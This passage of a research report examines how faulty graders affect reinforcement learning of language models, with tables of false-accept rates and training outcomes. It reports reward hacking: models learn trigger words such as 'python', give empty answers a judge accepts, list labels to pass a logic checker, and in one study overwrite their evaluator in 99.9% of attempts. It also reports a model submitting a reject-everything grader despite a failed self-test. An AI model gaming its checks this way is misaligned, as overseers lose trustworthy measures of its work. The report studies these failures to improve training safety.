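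*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) finds the same difficulty in AI developers' safety reports. One published result counts repeated runs of a single task, and another counts tasks that the model could attempt up to 30 times. Neither count can be used as a number of independent trials. The paper adds that a 0% reported without a denominator or rounding rule may not be exactly zero. If a developer rounds to whole percentages, 4 successes in 1,000 attempts appear as 0%.

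### Exploits outside the sample

An upper bound on how often a grader accepts wrong answers covers only the kinds of attack that the tester tried. After Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired their own checkers, the checkers accepted none of 171 ruined pieces of work, which gave an upper bound of 2.2% by the Wilson method. But all 171 came from three crude edits that emptied a file, filled it with spaces or replaced it with filler text. The team had also used those edits to find the flaws it repaired.

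They then left the checkers unchanged and tried edits that kept a file's structure but removed its content, such as a document with headings and no text, or a program whose functions did nothing. The checkers accepted 14 of 60, or 23.3%. Three of the 14 got through because the team had fixed the same flaw in one checker and overlooked it in three similar ones.

The checkers had at first accepted 21 of 67 such edits, but a review found that 7 of the 21 still met the stated requirement. For example, one task required tests without hardcoded delays, and deleting a test's content deletes its delays too. The team reviewed only the accepted edits, so any of the 46 refused edits that also met the requirement would still be in the denominator and make the rate slightly too low.

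Xin found an even sharper boundary in the SymPy-based grader with incomplete coverage. It accepts a number that differs from the correct answer by up to 0.01%, which is harmless for small numbers but lets 10,001 pass for 10,000. Xin tested it with answers that were wrong by one:

| Correct answer | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Below 10,000 | 0 of 1,081 |
| 10,000 or more | 206 of 206 |

A tester who used only the smaller numbers would calculate an upper bound of about 0.3% on the rate of accepted wrong answers. That bound would not apply to larger numbers, where the grader accepts every such error.

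### A grader that refuses everything

A grader that rejects every answer can't make a false accept, so Bhardwaj and colleagues require reporting a grader's false-reject rate alongside its false-accept rate. They also prove that requiring a second grader's approval as well can never raise the false-accept rate or lower the false-reject rate.

Language models often write graders that reject everything. Yin and colleagues gave 19 models the instructions and environment for 222 tasks and asked them to write a grader for each task. They ran the graders on 4,993 hidden test cases, of which 1,566 were correct solutions, including alternatives to the reference solution, and 3,427 were wrong, including 798 deliberate attacks. Their main score adds the percentage of correct solutions accepted to the percentage of wrong ones rejected and subtracts 100. When the grader always returns a verdict, this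 is Youden's J in percentage points, averaged over tasks.

| Grader written by | Attacks accepted | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.4% | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.5% | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 56.8% | 96.0% | 52.9 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 3.7% | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 |
| Nobody (refuses everything) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |

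If the attack rate alone decided the ranking, Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini would rank above GPT-6 Astra, and the grader that rejects every solution would rank above both. On tasks judged by the final state of a system, GPT-5.6 Sol's graders accepted 0.0% of attacks but only 23.0% of correct solutions. On coding tasks, 17 of the 19 models had an attack rate of 0.0%, yet their scores ranged from −25.9 to 76.9. Scores can be negative because a crash or missing verdict counts as an error on both correct and wrong solutions. Neither counts as an accepted attack, so crashes make the attack rate look better.

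In each of four runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote graders for the 222 tasks, and between 68 and 75 of them rejected every test case for their task. These graders caused at least 93% of the false rejects. One of them checked an agent that handled credit-card requests. The grader's list of permitted tools left out a harmless lookup that the task allowed, so it rejected all nine correct solutions.

Before submitting that grader, GPT-6 Astra had tested it on a solution meant to be correct. The test failed because the model had used up its budget for running the environment, and it submitted the grader anyway. Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty graders and found that 8 had never accepted a complete correct solution during the model's own tests. The other 8 had, but the model had tested them only on solutions that fitted their mistaken assumptions. Testing a grader on one correct solution is therefore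 enough to catch one that rejects everything, but finding narrower errors takes several different correct solutions.

### What a report should state

A report of a low or zero rate needs five things:

- **Counts:** how many wrong completions the tester submitted and how many the grader accepted, with N/A if there were none to submit.
- **Coverage:** how many of them the grader examined, and how many of the attacks work on a weaker grader.
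- **Attacker and budget:** who or what wrote the attacks, what it could see, and how many attempts it had.
- **Upper bound:** the bound on the rate, and what the tester treated as an independent attempt.
- **False-reject rate:** the result on correct completions in varied forms, with its own counts.

Applied to three of the zeros reported so far, these items give very different pictures:

| | jsonschema | SymPy-based grader in Ray's study | KernelBench, final relaxed grader |
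|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong completions accepted | 0 of 80 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 133 |
| Coverage | 0 examined | 36 examined | about 82 attacks worked on the original grader |
| Attacker | fixed templates | fixed templates | Gemini 3.1 Pro with 15 known exploits, without the grader's code |
| 95% upper bound | none | 8% of examined answers, if independent | 2.2% to 18%, depending on independence |
| Correct work refused | N/A | 0 of 40 | 2% of Gemini's honest solutions, 8% of Claude Opus 4.7's |

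## Whether the measured rate predicts what training does

A false-accept rate describes a grader's verdicts on one set of completions, but training changes the completions a model produces. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models to do sums with deliberately faulty graders. A grader that accepted half of all wrong answers at random lowered the models' accuracy by 3 to 6 points, while one that accepted any answer containing the word "python" left them almost unable to add.

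### Errors that change from one attempt to the next

A random grading error doesn't depend on the content of the answer, so a wrong answer that passes once may fail the next time. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* simulated such errors on MBPP. For each problem, the model Qwen3 8B wrote a group of programs, and the researchers inverted all of the group's test results with a fixed probability. They made a new random draw each time the problem came up again.

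Without noise, the model's average test score on held-out problems was 0.890. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the score stayed within 1 point of that, and with 30% it was 2 points lower. At 40% it dropped substantially. Zhang cites this work as showing a tolerance of up to 15% noise, but the paper gives no threshold. At 20% noise, the 95% interval for the change in score runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

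The model can tolerate this much noise because training compares each program only with the others in its group. Inverting all of a group's results reverses the group's update to the model. If a share q of groups is inverted, the average update is (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q times what it would be without noise, which is 60% at q = 20%. Inverting the results of single programs scrambles the ranking within a group and seems to do more harm. At 10% noise, it lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, though only two runs support that figure.

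In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived a general threshold for random errors. The threshold depends on Youden's J, which is the slope 1 − FRR − FAR from the first section.

If b is the share of wrong completions that the model produces for a problem, then in Rad and colleagues' simplified model of training it changes as

$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2$$

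where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Apart from J, every quantity in the formula is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. Above zero, wrong completions die out. At zero, nothing changes on average, and below zero the wrong completions take over. A grader that refuses 5% of correct answers could therefore accept almost 95% of wrong ones and still teach the model something. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B on Python tasks with artificial noise and found the change of direction where the formula puts it.

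According to the theory, when J is above the threshold, noise affects only how long training takes. But real runs stop before the difference in scores disappears. At J = 0.3, Gupta and Joshi report final scores of 16.0 when most errors were false rejects and 14.6 when most were false accepts, compared with 20.8 without noise. They also cite an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although J was still 0.4. So even for random errors, the threshold is a rough guide.

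### When the same wrong answer always passes

In Rad and colleagues' model, every wrong completion has the same chance of passing. But a faulty program that passes a weak unit test once will pass it every time.

Suppose a grader accepts any answer that contains a certain phrase, makes no other errors, and the phrase appears in 1% of the untrained model's wrong answers. The false-accept rate is 1% and J is 0.99, so the grader looks excellent. But a model that solves 20% of the problems earns an average reward of 0.2 for an honest attempt and 1 for including the phrase. As the model learns to include it, the false-accept rate climbs towards 100% and J falls towards zero. The formula may still give the right direction at each moment, but the J measured before training is out of date. Rad and colleagues note that both error rates can drift during training.

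Egashira and colleagues tested this on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where the true answer is always known. Both models started at about 20% accuracy.

| Grader's error | Qwen3 1.7B after training | OLMo3 7B after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Refuses half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
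| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

With the grader that accepted near misses, the false-accept rate reached nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every completion then earned the same reward, so the model could learn nothing more from comparing them, and accuracy stopped rising. Rewarding the word "Certainly" had a similar effect, because the models put it at the start of an otherwise normal solution. When the grader rewarded "python", they learned to write code and invent its output instead of doing the arithmetic.

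Persistent false rejects did much less damage. One grader rejected every correct answer written in English, so its false-reject rate started near 100%, but Qwen switched to answering in Chinese and kept learning.

A trigger phrase's effect depended largely on how often the untrained model used it and whether the completions that contained it were truly better or worse than the rest of their group. Egashira and colleagues call the second factor the conditional advantage. OLMo's completions with "reason step by" and with "let me verify" were worse than average by nearly the same amount (−0.13 and −0.14). "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of completions, and rewarding it drove accuracy down to 2%. "Let me verify" appeared in 5.9%, and the model stopped using it and ended at 89% accuracy.

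Training can go worse with a grader that has a lower initial false-accept rate. When Egashira and colleagues limited their near-miss graders to accepting errors on only one side of the right answer, they halved the range of wrong answers that passed, which lowered the initial rate. But training went worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the one-sided reward pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate systematically.

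A persistent error must also occur reliably to do the most harm. When the grader accepted "python" answers only half the time, the models didn't exploit the error and learned almost as well as with a correct grader. A patch that blocks an exploit only part of the time may therefore still help. Egashira and colleagues planted all these errors in a single arithmetic task, so their results show what persistent errors can do, but not how often real graders contain them.

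### Training on MBPP's own weak tests

Zhang's July 2026 experiment used naturally occurring grading errors. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B in two sets of runs, both on the same 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps, with the same five random seeds. One set used the original tests for reward, and the other used only the extra tests from MBPP+, the EvalPlus extension of MBPP. Zhang then scored both sets on 292 held-out tasks, using extra tests of the same kind.

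Before training, Zhang audited the original tests by having the untrained model write 16 programs per task. For each task, Zhang took the programs that passed the original tests and recorded what share of them failed the extra tests. In this report's terms, that is the task's wrong share of accepts, as judged by the extra tests.

Zhang preregistered the main questions, fixing the analysis and the criteria for success before the relevant data existed. These results are confirmatory:

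- **Held-out performance:** the runs with the extra tests ended 0.20 points ahead. The one-sided 95% upper bound was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points that Zhang had set as an acceptable loss.
- **Where the reward leaked:** the audit's ranking of tasks matched the ranking by suspect rewards during training, with a correlation of 0.80. On the tasks that the audit had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others.
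- **Replication:** the correlation was 0.81 for DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and 0.70 for Llama 3.2 1B.
- **Longer training:** in new runs of 800 steps with those two models, the suspect share of rewards did not grow. For Llama the test was weak, and would have missed a rise of four points more often than not.

The small held-out difference is only limited evidence that the weak tests did little harm, because training improved the models very little. Both sets of runs gained 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 on the HumanEval tasks, or about 2 points overall. The upper bound on the difference is 0.75 points, so the weak tests could have reduced the gain by more than a third. A training run that improved the model more would give a stricter check of their effect.

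The other findings are exploratory because Zhang chose or interpreted the analyses after seeing data. Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests than with the extra tests, but there was no matching gain on held-out tasks, so judging progress by training reward would have greatly overstated the model's improvement.

Zhang also argues that training selected errors the models already made rather than teaching them new ones. The suspect share of rewards was at its long-run level from the first training steps. On the task where the most wrong programs persisted, all 55 programs verified as wrong were different, so the model had not settled on a single trick. The untrained models already produced most of the same characteristic wrong outputs.

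Part of the reason is that training compares programs within a group. When a group contains both a correct program and a wrong one that passes, both earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor the wrong one. If every accepted program in the group is wrong, training reinforces only wrong programs. According to the extra tests, this happened in 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted program.

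One exploratory result suggests the opposite. On held-out tasks with weak original tests, the runs trained on the extra tests did 1.6 points better. But five tasks account for 60% of that difference, and with DeepSeek-Coder, the runs trained on the extra tests did worse by a similar amount.

### The stricter tests were also wrong

Zhang audited the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and could verify that 1,342 of them (47.57%) were wrong. The 95% interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because the programs cluster in a limited number of tasks. For the rest, Zhang mostly found causes other than a faulty program. Some extra tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the task didn't allow, or required a particular convention, and some programs ran out of time.

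About 15% of the programs rewarded by the original tests failed the extra ones. If only verified errors count, about 7% of the accepted programs were wrong.

Zhang reached the 47.57% figure after several attempts. In a first hand check of 24 programs, 8 verdicts depended on peculiarities of the tests. In a second check, Zhang overturned 6 of 20 verdicts that a program was wrong. Zhang then wrote explicit rules and applied them to every program. As the rules improved, the verified share fell from 69% to 60% and then to 48%. Another revision might lower the share again, since each new rule could only reduce the number of programs counted as wrong.

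The stricter suite also missed errors. MBPP+ combines new tests with the original ones, but Zhang used only the new tests, and 1.4% of the programs rewarded for passing them failed the original tests.

This also affects how to interpret the correlation of 0.80. The audit and the later measurement both used the extra tests as the reference check, so a faulty extra test would raise both numbers for its task. The correlation shows that the two suites keep disagreeing on the same tasks during training, but it is weaker evidence about which tasks reward programs that are actually wrong. This distinction matters less for repairs because the disagreements are concentrated in relatively few tasks. Zhang estimates that fixing the tests for 18 tasks, whichever suite is at fault, would remove about half of the disagreements.

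### Training that found the exploit

Other training runs went badly, including those with the fine-tuned maths judge and the early *Gaia2* grader described above. Gupta and Joshi's survey of October 2026 describes more such cases. According to the survey, Helff and colleagues' *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studied logic tasks that require a model to infer a general rule. The checker tested only the rule's labels for the given examples, so a model could pass by listing those labels. One trained model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. In a training run, the checker's reward and the true reward diverged from about step 250, and the gap reached 3.5 out of 10 by step 500. A check that also required the rule to work on an equivalent version of the problem kept the gap near zero.

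Wu and Tang, also cited by Gupta and Joshi, gave models coding tasks in an environment where they could overwrite the program that evaluated them. By the end, Phi-4-mini exploited this in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the LeetCode programming problems used to measure its real ability. Its first tries at overwriting the evaluator failed, and it went back to trying to solve the tasks before it tried the exploit again and succeeded. An audit during that middle period would have found a low rate of exploits, shortly before the model began exploiting the evaluator in nearly every attempt.

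Even perfect knowledge of the grader before training wouldn't always be enough to predict the result. Gupta and Joshi describe ten runs on competition maths that used the same yes-or-no judge and differed only in the random seed. Five of the ten collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. Any rate measured on the untrained model would have been the same for all ten.

A less clear case comes from *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, which also trained Qwen3 8B with each of two model judges in place of the unit tests. The model's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the score then declined while the judge's reward kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct programs, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones. The paper has one run per judge and doesn't identify an exploit,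 so simple inaccuracy in the smaller judge could explain part of the difference.

### What separates harmless errors from harmful ones

The effect of a false accept on training depends most clearly on whether the model can produce the answer that triggers it. When Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, the model never wrote the word during training and learned as if the grader had no flaw. In *Countdown-Code*, only two of eight models learned to manipulate the test script through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which contained the exploit. Two of the six began manipulating the script within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed.

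Whether one exploit works on many tasks probably also matters. The word "python", an empty answer and an overwritten test script all earn rewards on many tasks, so each success makes the next more likely. A gap in one MBPP test suite lets a specific bug pass in one program, but that bug is of little use on other tasks. This would explain why Zhang's models didn't learn to exploit the tests even though false accepts were common. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by varying how widely an exploit works while keeping the false-accept rate fixed.

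Model size alone explains less. Egashira and colleagues found the same pattern of delay, plateau and collapse in a model with 32 billion parameters. In *Countdown-Code*, the two models that exploited the script after fine-tuning were both Qwen models, while the similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B resisted. Larger models may still be at greater risk because they can reach more exploits, as the stronger attackers in the benchmark audits did. Gupta and Joshi note that the trained models in their survey rarely exceed 32 billion parameters. Zhang's have at most 1.5 billion, so neither work can establish how a weak test suite affects a frontier model.

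Training length matters too, but no number of steps is a safe limit. The times below come from Gupta and Joshi, except the last row, which comes from Zhang.

| Flaw in the grader | When exploitation appeared |
|---|---|
| Eight biases planted in a judge that scores by rubric | steps 68 to 478 for six, never for two |
| Test script that the model can change, after fine-tuning on examples | within 100 steps |
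| Judge that accepts empty answers | by about step 170, in half of the runs |
| Logic checker that tests only labels | from about step 250 |
| Fine-tuned maths judge | about step 450 |
| Weak MBPP tests | no growth in 800 steps |

A step covers a different amount of training in each study, so the times are only roughly comparable. Still, Zhang's runs were long enough for several other exploits to have taken over, so the length of training is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

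An audit before training can also miss an exploit that the model later produces. Zhang's audit drew 4,000 programs for the training tasks, so it had about a two-in-three chance of missing an exploit that appears once in 10,000 completions. A training run with 128,000 completions, like Egashira and colleagues', would produce and reward that exploit about 13 times even if its frequency never rose. Zhang saw a milder form of this problem when programs written during training revealed disagreements between the test suites on 74 tasks that the audit had found clean.

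Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted reward alongside the training reward. If running the trusted check at every step is impractical, occasional use can still help. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty grader with a correct one at every tenth step, which largely prevented the plateaus. They needed to use it at every second step to stop the "python" collapse. In most cases the models kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.
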